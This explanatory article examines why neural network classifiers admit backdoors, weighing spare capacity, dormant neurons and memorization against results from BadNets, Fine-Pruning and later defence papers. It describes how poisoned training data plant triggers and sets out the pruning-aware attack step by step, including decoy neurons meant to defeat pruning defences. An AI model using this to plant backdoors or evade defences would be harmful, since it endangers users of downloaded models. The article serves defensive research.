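# Excess capacity, dormant neurons and memorization as explanations of backdoors in neural networks

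## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean for a network to have spare capacity?

A backdoor in a neural network, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern, the trigger, switches on. When the trigger appears, the network gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. On ordinary inputs the network works normally, so routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Backdoors are dangerous because many users pay someone else to train a network or download a finished one, as *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) pointed out, and they usually check it only on normal data. A common explanation of why backdoors are possible is that networks have more capacity than their normal task uses, and that they use the leftover capacity to learn the trigger. This explanation combines several claims that need separate evidence.

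A classifier might sort small colour photographs into ten classes, including airplanes, dogs and ships. An attacker picks 500 of its 50,000 training images, none of them airplanes, paints a small white patch in the bottom right corner of each, and changes each label to "airplane". Someone then trains the network on the whole set in the usual way. If the attack works, the trained network sorts ordinary photographs about as well as one trained on the unaltered images, but labels nearly any photograph with the patch as an airplane.

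Here the patch is the trigger and each of the 500 altered images is a poisoned example. The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set, here 500/50,000, or 1%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines this rate formally. Some attackers leave the labels alone and put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, which makes the poisoned examples harder to spot. Attackers can also insert a backdoor through malicious training code or direct changes to the weights, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences.

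Two numbers describe the result of a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that get the attacker's label. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) defines it as the probability that the network predicts the target label *t* for an image with the trigger, given that the true label is not *t*. This definition excludes images that already belong to the target class, because labeling a real airplane "airplane" is no evidence of a backdoor. With 10,000 test photographs, 1,000 of them airplanes, the rate covers only the other 9,000. If the network labels 8,910 of those "airplane" when the patch is on, the attack success rate is 99%. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) instead used the fraction of all triggered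 test images that the network assigned to the target, and for an attack without a fixed target it used the relative loss of accuracy. Because papers define the attack success rate differently, small differences in it from one paper to another mean little.

Gu and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment on handwritten digits. A network trained on clean data reached 99.5% accuracy. They then added copies of training digits to the training set, each with a new label and one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They repeated this for each of the 90 ways to relabel one digit as another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label for at most 0.09% of test digits with the bright pixel.

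### The parts of a network

A network of this kind consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. For a whole layer, Gu and colleagues write this as *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ), where *a*ᵢ holds the outputs, or activations, of layer *i*. The usual choice for φ is the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged, so the same neuron can output zero for one image and a positive number for another. Liu and colleagues call a neuron "active" when its output is above zero and "dormant" when it equals zero. In practice, researchers average a neuron's output over many clean images and call the neuron dormant if the average is zero or close to it.

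Most layers in image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The neurons that share a filter form a channel. A filter in an early layer might respond to edges at a certain angle or to a white square.

Pruning means deleting neurons, filters or weights from a trained network. In a convolutional layer, pruning a neuron usually means removing a whole channel. Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further, here usually on clean data. Engineers first used pruning to reduce the computation a network needs, and fine-tuning to adapt it to new tasks. Researchers now also use both to study backdoors. A neuron is a backdoor neuron if deleting it weakens the backdoor, and a shared neuron if deleting it also lowers accuracy on clean data.

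### How much a network can store

Modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training data. The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes much like the running example, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "ship". They then trained standard networks on it without changing the training settings.

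A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters (about 33 per image), fitted all 50,000 random labels. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it scored 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. A plain network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons fitted 99.34% of the random labels. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels. On CIFAR-10, the fit was still perfect when random noise replaced the photographs.

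Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* distinct images of *d* numbers each.

1. Project every image onto a line, so that each has its own position, and number the images in that order.
2. Give the hidden layer *n* ReLU neurons and place their thresholds between the positions, so that image 1 activates only neuron 1, image 2 activates neurons 1 and 2, and so on.
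3. Set the output weights in the same order. The first weight gives image 1 its label, the second corrects the output for image 2, and no later weight disturbs an earlier image.

For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this comes to 102,352 weights, about 6% of the number in the small Inception network. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, and the experiments show that ordinary training finds such weights.

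*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that neural networks do not have high training error on random labels, as they would if they could in effect represent only simple functions despite their many parameters. Such a limit therefore cannot explain why networks work. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) accepts that networks are flexible but denies that this is special to them. He argues that a model class can be very flexible and still have a soft preference for simple solutions that agree with the data. This matters for backdoors because a network may be able to store a great deal and still not do so when a simple rule fits.

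A network's spare capacity is limited. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks of eight widths on fractions of CIFAR-10, from a sixteenth of the images to all of them. Fitting more random labels required wider networks, and the required width grew roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of images. They stopped each run after 100 passes through the data, so the limit they measured depends on both how much a network can hold and how much it can learn in that time.

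The random-label result doesn't show how much capacity remains free in a network that has learned to classify photographs correctly, because in the main experiment the network had no real task and could use all its capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues also ran a variant closer to poisoning, in which they randomized only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption and still learned from the remaining signal, so one network can learn a real task and memorize many exceptions at once. But test accuracy fell steadily as the corruption grew, whereas a good backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. This is probably because the backdoor's patch lets the network tell the exceptions from everything else.

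### What "spare" can mean

Liu and colleagues wrote that the success of backdoor attacks "implies that the victim DNNs have spare learning capacity". This idea is still standard background. For example, *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) states without argument that the attacker exploits over-parameterization to make the network learn the trigger. Such statements may mean any of three things.

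The most concrete sense of spare capacity is idle neurons. Liu and colleagues moved directly from spare learning capacity to neurons that are dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones, a pattern Gu and colleagues had reported. Whether a neuron is idle in this sense depends on the trained network and the set of clean images, and anyone can measure it by running the images through the network and recording activations. But spare capacity alone doesn't imply idle neurons, because a network's ability to do two things doesn't determine which neurons do them.

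Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define spare capacity more abstractly, as the functions a model class can still express once it has to be right on all clean data. No clean photograph in the running example has a white patch in the corner, so the clean data don't determine what the network should output for photographs that do. The class has room for the backdoor if it contains a function that is correct on every clean photograph and outputs "airplane" on every patched one. Manoj and Blum measure this room with a count called the memorization capacity. It depends on the model class, the clean data and the correct labelling, and could in principle be calculated before any training.

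A network can also use capacity to store individual examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), by Vitaly Feldman, calls a training example's label memorized if the model predicts it after training with that example but would be unlikely to predict it after training without it. The random labels of Zhang and colleagues are the extreme case, because the other 49,999 images don't help to predict the label of any one image. Manoj and Blum distinguish their measure, despite its name, from this sense of memorization, because it requires correct behaviour on the clean data as well as arbitrary labels outside it.

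Even a very simple network can memorize arbitrary labels without having idle neurons. In the two-layer construction above, every hidden neuron is active on at least one training image, and most are active on thousands, yet the network stores 50,000 arbitrary labels. A network also doesn't have to store each label separately. Attri and Guth found that when their networks had more random labels to learn, they needed fewer passes over each image to fit them, which should not happen if each label were stored in its own place.

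### Three claims

Matching these meanings, the capacity explanation of backdoors divides into three claims:

- The room claim: the model class can express the backdoor on top of correct behaviour on clean data.
- The location claim: the backdoor sits in neurons that clean data leaves dormant.
- The memorization claim: the network stores poisoned examples individually, as it stores rare or mislabelled ones.

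Each can hold when the other two do not. A linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels, can have room alone in a two-class version of the running example. If the corner is black in every clean photograph, the weights on the corner pixels have no effect on clean inputs, and poisoned training can set them so that a white patch tips the sum towards "airplane". Manoj and Blum prove a general form of this, in which the clean data occupy only some of the directions in the input space and the trigger is a shift at right angles to all of them. The classifier has no hidden neurons, so no dormant neurons hold the backdoor. It also doesn't memorize the poisoned examples in Feldman's sense, provided there are enough of them, because if one is left out, training on the other 499 still teaches the classifier to label it "airplane".

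The location claim could be true even if the network had no spare capacity. Suppose a network is so small that it needs every neuron to classify clean photographs. Poisoned training might change a few of those neurons so that they respond only to the patch. Someone who inspected the trained network would find the backdoor in neurons that are dormant on clean images, and might wrongly conclude that those neurons had always been unused. In fact, changing them would have lowered the network's clean accuracy.

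A model can memorize poisoned examples without having the capacity for a backdoor. Suppose we attach a table with 500 entries to a fixed, clean classifier, and each entry overrides the label of one exact image. Training fills the table with the poisoned examples, and deleting an example from the training set deletes its entry, so every poisoned example counts as memorized. A new photograph with the patch is not in the table, so it gets its correct label. No setting of the table can express the rule "patch means airplane". Real networks that memorize do generalize, but not usefully. When Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels, the networks agreed on the training images but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones. A trigger has to work on images the network has never processed, and in the digit experiment it did so more than 99.9% of the time.

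The claim that a network had room for a backdoor is always true if the backdoor works without reducing clean accuracy, because the backdoored network itself performs both the original task and the backdoor behavior. The claim therefore adds little once an attack has succeeded. It is informative when we can use it to predict something in advance, such as which learning problems resist backdoors altogether or whether larger networks learn triggers more easily.

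Even in a network with spare capacity, the way the network learns features may determine how easily a backdoor can be planted. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) list excess capacity and a rival account, in which a trigger is simply a strong misleading feature of the training data, before developing their own explanation based on feature learning. They solved exactly a model with a single trainable nonlinear neuron and compared it with a model whose features stay fixed. With fixed features, an attacker who cuts the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times stronger. When the neuron can align itself with the trigger, the same cut requires a trigger only about three times stronger. In networks they trained on digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, a weaker trigger was also enough with feature learning than with fixed features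 at every poison rate.

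## Why did researchers come to think that triggers sit in dormant neurons?

The idea goes back to two papers from overlapping teams at New York University, published in 2017 and 2018. Gu and colleagues examined networks they had backdoored and reported neurons that responded only to the trigger. Liu and colleagues took this as the usual pattern and built a defence on it. They also trained a network that did not follow this pattern, but later accounts often omit this.

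### One network in place of three

Gu and colleagues first asked how an attacker with complete freedom over the design would build a backdoor. Suppose the attacker wants a digit classifier to add one to the label of any digit with the trigger, so that a triggered 3 is labeled 4. The easy way is to take two copies of an ordinary classifier and shift the output labels of one copy by one. A third network checks only for the trigger. The system outputs the shifted label if the trigger is present and the normal label otherwise. Accuracy on clean digits can't drop, because they still go through an unaltered classifier.

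A real attacker usually can't add two extra networks, because the customer specifies the architecture and would notice them. The attacker can only choose the weights, so the question was whether one network of ordinary size could do the work of all three.

A standard network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones learned the shift-by-one attack from poisoned data. Its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network trained on clean data, and it missed the attacker's label on only 0.56% of triggered digits. These figures don't show how the weights produce this behaviour. But if training had found something like the three-network design, part of the network would detect the trigger and serve no purpose on clean images.

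Gu and colleagues first looked at the filters in the initial convolutional layer of two networks, one trained with a single bright pixel as the trigger and the other with a small pattern of bright pixels. They displayed each network's 16 filters, which are five-by-five grids of weights, as small pictures. In both networks, some filters appeared to be dedicated to recognizing the trigger.

This was a judgement by eye. A filter that resembles the trigger may not be dormant on clean images, because it slides over the whole image and might also respond to the tip of a pen stroke. The comparison also didn't involve deleting the filters to see whether the backdoor disappeared.

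The next network was larger and classified photographs of American traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a sticky note on the sign. With any of the three, the backdoored networks labeled more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues again searched for dedicated filters and found none. They suggested that this was partly because signs and the triggers on them appear at many sizes and angles in photographs. Later layers of an image network combine simple features such as edges into shapes, and the network might build its trigger detector the same way, over several layers.

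Gu and colleagues averaged the output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered images, then compared the two averages. The activations they published come from a network that was trained to give triggered signs a random wrong label and classified only 1.3% of them correctly. They described three groups of neurons as active if and only if the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in the layer.

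This comparison is the main source of the dormant-neuron idea. It is better evidence than the filter pictures because it measures activity on real inputs. But a neuron's average activation can be close to zero even if the neuron is active on a few clean images, so the comparison doesn't establish that these neurons are active only when the trigger is present.

An experiment in the same paper gives some reason for doubt. Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs by retraining the fully connected layers, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly, and the same neurons fired on the triggered signs. To strengthen the attack, they multiplied the incoming weights of those neurons by a factor *k* before the user's retraining. They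 expected this to lower accuracy on triggered signs but have little effect on clean ones.

With *k* = 20, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. With *k* = 100, the figures were 30.8% and 59.4%. If the neurons had output zero on every clean Swedish sign both before and after the change, clean accuracy should have barely changed. The 15.5-point loss at *k* = 100 means that some of them were active on clean signs, at least after the change. They may have been weakly active all along, or a negative bias may have kept them silent until the larger weights outweighed it. The experiment doesn't show which, but in both cases the neurons were less separate from the clean task than "dedicated" suggests.

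Gu and colleagues thought that backdoors would be hard to detect, but that it might be possible to find the parts of a network that are never active during validation and inspect them.

### From spare capacity to a defence

Liu and colleagues turned this suggestion into a method. They first found the same kind of dormant neurons in a face recognition network and a speech recognition network. If backdoors use spare capacity through such neurons, a defender should be able to disable one without knowing the trigger, by deleting the neurons that clean inputs don't use:

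1. Run clean validation inputs through the network and record the average output of each neuron.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on the clean inputs again.
3. Repeat until accuracy has fallen below a level chosen in advance.

Engineers already knew that they could remove a large share of a network's neurons with little loss of accuracy. In these experiments, the pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons deleted were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next were active on triggered inputs but not on clean ones, and deleting them lowered the attack success rate while accuracy on clean inputs held steady. In the last phase, the defence began deleting neurons that were active on clean inputs, and it stopped when accuracy on those inputs started to drop.

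Liu and colleagues tested this on three backdoors from earlier work:

- The face network recognized 1,283 people, and the trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacker added the sunglasses to the faces of 180 people in the training data and relabeled them as the target person.
- The speech network recognized spoken digits. A noise pattern served as the trigger and moved each digit up by one. The attacker added 300 poisoned recordings to 3,000 clean ones.
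- The traffic-sign network followed the earlier attack with a sticky note and random wrong labels. The attacker added a poisoned copy of every training image.

When they stopped pruning at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. In all three networks, the rate fell sharply after they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer, when clean accuracy was still close to its original value.

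This is evidence for the location claim, that the backdoor sits in neurons that stay dormant on clean data. Deleting neurons in an order based only on their activity on clean data removed the ones the backdoor needed before most of the ones the clean task needed. If the two tasks had relied on the same neurons to the same degree, the attack success rate and clean accuracy should have fallen together.

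This evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figures, because Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer. They chose it because later layers represent features more sparsely, so deleting a neuron there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. That choice makes sense for a defence, but the experiment can't show where earlier layers process the trigger. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, four convolutional layers come before the one they pruned.

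The ranking also measures relative activity. A neuron with a low average might be inactive on every clean image, active on a few, or slightly active on all, and the defence treats these cases alike. A defender who accepts a 4% loss of accuracy is also deleting neurons that the clean task uses. Even after this pruning, some of the speech backdoor and over a third of the traffic-sign backdoor remained. Later pruning defences rank neurons by other criteria, partly because this one misses some backdoors.

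The same results complicate the link between dormancy and capacity. In each network, more than two thirds of the layer's neurons could be pruned before the attack success rate fell sharply. Many of those neurons were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so the backdoor was not using them either.

### Why clean training should leave a dormant neuron alone

A defender who can train the network can also fine-tune it on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. Liu and colleagues found that this didn't always work, and they attributed the failures to backdoor neurons being dormant on clean inputs. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the weights of these neurons, so fine-tuning doesn't need to change them. Gradient descent, the standard training method, updates a neuron's weights only if at least one training input activates the neuron.

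A single ReLU neuron shows how this works. Let *x* be the average brightness of a photograph, from 0 to 1, and let *p* be 1 if the white patch is present and 0 if it isn't. The neuron computes

*h* = max(0, 0.2*x* + 3*p* − 1)

and adds 4*h* to the network's score for "airplane".

For a clean photograph of a dog with *x* = 0.5, the sum inside the brackets is 0.1 + 0 − 1 = −0.9, so the neuron outputs 0. With the patch, the sum is 0.1 + 3 − 1 = 2.1, and the neuron adds 8.4 to the airplane score. No clean photograph can activate the neuron, because the sum is never higher than −0.8 without the patch.

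Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes when that weight changes. Suppose the network gives the clean dog photograph a 30% probability of being an airplane. With the usual loss function, the gradient for the airplane score is then 0.3. Working backwards from there:

- The gradient for the outgoing weight is 0.3 times the neuron's output, or 0.3 × 0 = 0.
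- The gradient for the bias is 0.3 × 4 × *s*, where *s* is the slope of the ReLU. The slope is 0 when the sum is negative, so this gradient is 0 too.
- The gradient for each incoming weight is the same product times the corresponding input, so it is also 0.

When the network makes an error on a clean photograph, training corrects it by changing other neurons and leaves the dormant neuron unchanged. The same is true of every clean photograph, so training on a million of them would not change the neuron either.

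Fine-tuning on a triggered photograph with its correct label would weaken the neuron considerably. Suppose the network assigns a 99% probability to "airplane" for the dog with the patch, and training uses a learning rate of 0.1. A single step would lower the outgoing weight from 4 to about 3.8, the weight on the patch from 3 to about 2.6 and the bias from −1 to about −1.4. The neuron would then add about 4.6 to the airplane score instead of 8.4. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, so the fine-tuning data contain no such photograph.

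ReLU neurons are known to die during training. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a paper on pruning, defines a dead neuron as one that becomes and remains inactive on the entire training set, and explains that it has difficulty recovering because its incoming weights get zero or very small gradients. A backdoor neuron would be a special case, since it is active on the poisoned training set and becomes inactive only when the defender switches to clean data.

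The argument that this fact protects backdoors requires the neuron to be inactive on every clean image. If the bias in the example were −0.1 instead of −1, a very bright clean photograph with *x* = 1 would give a sum of 0.1, and the neuron would be barely active. But the slope of the ReLU is 1 for any positive sum, so the gradient for the bias would be 0.3 × 4 × 1 = 1.2, the same as if the neuron's output were 10. A neuron can therefore have a very low average activation and still receive substantial updates from the few images that activate it. Liu and colleagues measured averages, and they stated the argument in both a strict form (no activation, no update) and a looser one (low activation, gradients close to zero), but only the strict form follows from the mathematics.

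Even a neuron with no gradient can lose its influence in a deep network. Fine-tuning changes the layers before the neuron, which may shift its inputs on a clean image until it becomes active. Fine-tuning also changes the layers after the neuron, which may stop passing its signal to the output. Many training procedures also include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, even those with no gradient.

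### How the argument fared

The results in the same paper allow a direct test. If backdoor neurons get no updates from clean data, fine-tuning alone should leave all three backdoors more or less intact. Liu and colleagues reported these attack success rates for the ordinary attacks:

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
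| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic sign backdoor fits the argument well, since fine-tuning lowered its attack success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1%. The speech backdoor's success rate fell by almost half, which fits badly unless many of its neurons were active on some clean recordings. The face backdoor doesn't fit at all, because fine-tuning removed it completely and left clean accuracy at 97.8%.

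The face result is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation, because Liu and colleagues had used the same network to illustrate dormant neurons, which they called "clearly visible" in the plot of average activations. Even in this clearest case of apparent dormancy, fine-tuning on clean data was enough to remove the backdoor. They noted that fine-tuning does not always fail, but they explained only the failures. The face neurons may have been silent on average but active on some images, or fine-tuning may have disabled the backdoor through other layers. Their experiments don't show which of these happened.

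Combining pruning with fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone for speech and traffic signs, and the paper recommends this combination, which it calls fine-pruning, as a defence. The zero-gradient argument could explain the improvement, since pruning deletes exactly the neurons that fine-tuning can't change. But the improvement doesn't confirm that explanation, because pruning would help against any backdoor that depends on neurons with low activity on clean inputs, whatever their gradients.

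An early check by other researchers gave a different result for faces. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained the same type of face network on the same collection of faces, but used a small white square as the trigger instead of sunglasses. One pass of fine-tuning over a tenth of the clean training data lowered the attack success rate only from 97.2% to 95.1%. The rate also stayed above 93% in three other networks with white-square triggers. These results don't support the zero-gradient argument, because the neurons that responded most to the trigger were not dormant on clean images. The 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activity rose most when the trigger was present still had, on clean images, between about 12% and 25% of their average activity on triggered ones.

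The two face results may differ because of training length. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned until the network stopped improving, whereas Wang and colleagues made a single pass. Later experiments also suggest that training length matters. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), a patch backdoor in a classifier for German traffic signs faded slowly while the network trained on clean Belgian signs. If the relevant gradients were exactly zero and stayed zero, longer training would make no difference.

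Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) measured the gradients directly in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a trigger that blends a faint image over the whole photograph, and fine-tuned it for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data. The backdoor largely survived, with the attack success rate falling from 97.71% to 82.22%. They then ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed their activity, and compared their gradients at the start of fine-tuning. The gradients were very small for all neurons, with no marked difference between the two ends of the ranking. If dormancy had protected the backdoor, the neurons most affected by the trigger should have had much smaller gradients than the rest.

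Zhu and colleagues give a simpler explanation than the zero-gradient argument. A backdoored network already fits clean data well, so further training on clean data changes little in the network, including the backdoor. This also explains why backdoors can survive in active neurons. The test used only one network and one batch of images, so it can't rule out that dormancy protects other backdoors, but it is the most direct of these tests, and its result is evidence against the zero-gradient argument.

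In the same paper, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of a patch backdoor of the original kind from 93.79% to 1.70%, while the blended trigger survived. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), clean fine-tuning also failed against most attacks, with the patch attack as the exception. These results are hard to reconcile with the history of the dormant-neuron account, which came from work on small, distinct triggers, because clean fine-tuning removed those triggers most easily in these later tests.

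The size of the training steps also matters. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate while fine-tuning whole networks on clean data. This lowered the attack success rate of a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 8.2%, with clean accuracy at 93.7%. A silent neuron has a gradient of zero, so larger steps could not have changed it directly. Either the neurons important to the backdoor were not silent, or large changes elsewhere in the network activated them or stopped them from affecting the output.

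The argument is still in use. *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting and removing backdoors, states that clean fine-tuning fails because clean data does not activate the backdoor. This is true of the backdoor's behaviour, since by definition clean images don't produce the attacker's label, but clean data may still activate the neurons involved.

### A backdoor without dormant neurons

Liu and colleagues supplied the best counterexample to the location claim themselves. Having proposed pruning as a defence, they asked how an attacker who expected it would respond, and whether one could put the clean and the backdoor behaviour into the same set of neurons. Their "pruning-aware" attack works as follows:

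1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Delete the neurons that are dormant on clean inputs.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data. If clean accuracy or the attack success rate is too low, put a neuron back and train again.
4. Put all the deleted neurons back, with lower biases so that they stay dormant on clean inputs.

The last step is necessary because the customer expects a network of the original size. The restored neurons act as decoys. A defender who starts by pruning the neurons that are least active on clean inputs will delete these first, and they play no part in the backdoor.

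The attack worked about as well as the ordinary one. Its success rate did not change for faces and speech, and fell from 99% to 90% for traffic signs. Clean accuracy hardly changed for faces and speech, and fell from 84.9% to 82.0% for traffic signs. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and both kinds of input activated the same remaining neurons. The active neurons made up about 3% of the layer in the traffic-sign network (roughly 8 of 256 channels) and 15% in the speech network (roughly 38 of 256).

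Pruning no longer worked as a defence. In the face network, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time the attack success rate fell. In the speech network, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. The traffic-sign backdoor stayed strong while clean accuracy declined.

Liu and colleagues offered two explanations of how the same neurons can serve both purposes. One is that the trigger suppresses neurons that are active on clean images. Suppose a neuron responds to fur and adds 6 to the score for "dog". If the patch enters this neuron with a large negative weight, the neuron outputs zero when the patch is present. The dog score then loses 6 points, which may be enough for "airplane" to win without any neuron having to switch on.

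The other explanation is that the trigger changes how strongly a neuron is active. A ReLU output has no upper limit. A neuron might output between 0 and 2 on clean photographs and 10 on photographs with the patch, and add its output to the airplane score. If the correct class usually scores 5 points higher than airplane, an output of 2 or less rarely changes the answer, but an output of 10 nearly always does. A defender who checks only whether the neuron is active on clean images would find nothing unusual. Liu and colleagues didn't test which of these mechanisms their networks used.

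Two tasks can also activate the same neurons without both depending on them. In the face network, pruning destroyed most of the clean accuracy before it affected the backdoor, so the clean task needed many neurons that triggered inputs activated but the backdoor could do without. The speech network comes closer to shared dependence, because clean accuracy and the attack success rate both declined gradually during pruning. Later researchers measured shared dependence more directly by deleting individual neurons and recording the effect on both tasks.

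The counterexample also provides another test of the zero-gradient argument. If the argument is right, fine-tuning should work better here than against the ordinary attack, because clean inputs now activate the backdoor's neurons. It did work better for traffic signs, where it cut the attack success rate from 89.9% to 41.9%. It removed the face backdoor, as it had before. But it cut the speech backdoor's success rate only from 78% to 52%, a smaller drop than for the ordinary attack (77% to 43.5%). Pruning before fine-tuning brought the speech rate down to 0%, although in theory the pruning had removed only decoys.

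The pruning-aware attack shows that a backdoor doesn't need dormant neurons. The attacker first deletes the idle neurons, then trains the smaller network on both tasks, restoring a few neurons if necessary. A network can therefore have spare capacity without having spare neurons. The attack doesn't show that ordinary poisoning produces such networks, because Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who had full control over training and deliberately made the two tasks share neurons. Their ordinary attacks did produce neurons that were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. In 2018, the evidence for dormancy came from the last convolutional layer of a few image and speech networks, and the paper that based a defence on it also introduced the pruning-aware attack.

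## When does a learning problem leave room for a backdoor?

Researchers need a trained network to look for dormant neurons, but they can test before any training whether a learning problem leaves room for a backdoor. Manoj and Blum proved that, under their assumptions, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when the learning problem's memorization capacity is above zero.

### The rules of the attack

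The setting has two classes, with labels +1 and −1. A typical case is a spam filter, with an inconspicuous character as the trigger and "not spam" as the attacker's label. The framework has four parts:

- The true labeler *h*\* gives every input its correct label. It belongs to the model class *H*, the set of all functions the learner could end up with, so at least one available model makes no errors.
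- Clean inputs come from a distribution *D*, and each class makes up at least 2% of them.
- A patch function adds the trigger. It must leave the true label of clean inputs unchanged: spam with an odd character in it is still spam.
- The learner chooses a model from *H* with the lowest possible error on the training set, a rule known as empirical risk minimization.

The attacker knows the distribution, the true labeler and the permitted patches. They choose a target label *t*, a patch and a number *m*. They then draw *m* random clean examples whose true label is not *t*, apply the patch, relabel them *t* and add them to the training set.

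For the attack to succeed, some model in *H* must fit the clean and poisoned examples together without error. The learner's model must also, with probability at least 1 − δ, give label *t* to at least a fraction 1 − ε of new patched inputs from the other class, however many clean examples the learner has. Clean accuracy doesn't need a separate condition because, given enough clean examples, a model that fits them all will also be right on nearly all new ones.

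### An example with two input numbers

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂). The clean points are (1, 0), with label +1, and (−1, 0), with label −1, so the sign of *x*₁ gives the true label. The learner uses linear classifiers, which here output the sign of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The trigger adds 3 to *x*₂, which has no effect on the true label. The attacker's target is +1, so every poisoned example is (−1, 3) with label +1.

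The weights (1, 1) fit all the data:

| Point | Label in the training set | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), clean | +1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0), clean | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 3), poisoned | +1 | 2 |

The clean points require only that *w*₁ be positive. If *w*₁ is 1, every value of *w*₂ gives correct outputs on clean data, and every value above 1/3 also produces the backdoor. The spare capacity here is *w*₂, which the clean data don't determine.

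Now suppose the clean points are spread evenly from −3 to 3 in the second coordinate, while the first coordinate is still 1 or −1 and still decides the label. The point (−1, 3) is now a clean point with label −1. Adding the trigger to (−1, 0) gives the same point, but the attacker wants it labeled +1, and no classifier can give it both labels.

The conflict affects many other points too. The trigger moves the negative points to second coordinates between 0 and 6, and half of them land in the range that clean data already cover. Any classifier that labels clean data correctly therefore labels at least half of the triggered inputs correctly, so the attack fails.

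Spreading out the clean data blocks this trigger but not every trigger. If the attacker adds 7 instead of 3, the triggered negative points have second coordinates between 4 and 10. The weights (7, 2) then classify every clean point correctly and label every triggered point +1. Whether a learning problem leaves room for a backdoor depends on which inputs are possible and which triggers the attacker may use, as well as on the model and the clean data.

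### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum measure this room by counting how many sets of inputs a model class can label freely without making errors on clean data. In their definition, *H* can memorize *k* irrelevant sets on top of *h*\* if there are *k* nonempty sets of inputs *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ, with no input in common, that meet the following condition. For every choice of labels *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ from {+1, −1}, *H* contains a model *h* such that

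- *h*(*x*) = *b*ᵢ for every *x* in *X*ᵢ, and
- P(*h*(*x*) = *h*\*(*x*)) = 1 when *x* is a clean input drawn from *D*.

The memorization capacity is the largest number *k* of disjoint sets of inputs to which the hypothesis class can give any combination of labels while still classifying clean data correctly. The sets are called "irrelevant" because clean inputs fall in them with probability zero. Otherwise, at least one of the two labels for a set would cause errors on clean data. To analyse an attack, we count only the sets produced by adding a permitted trigger to every input of the non-target class.

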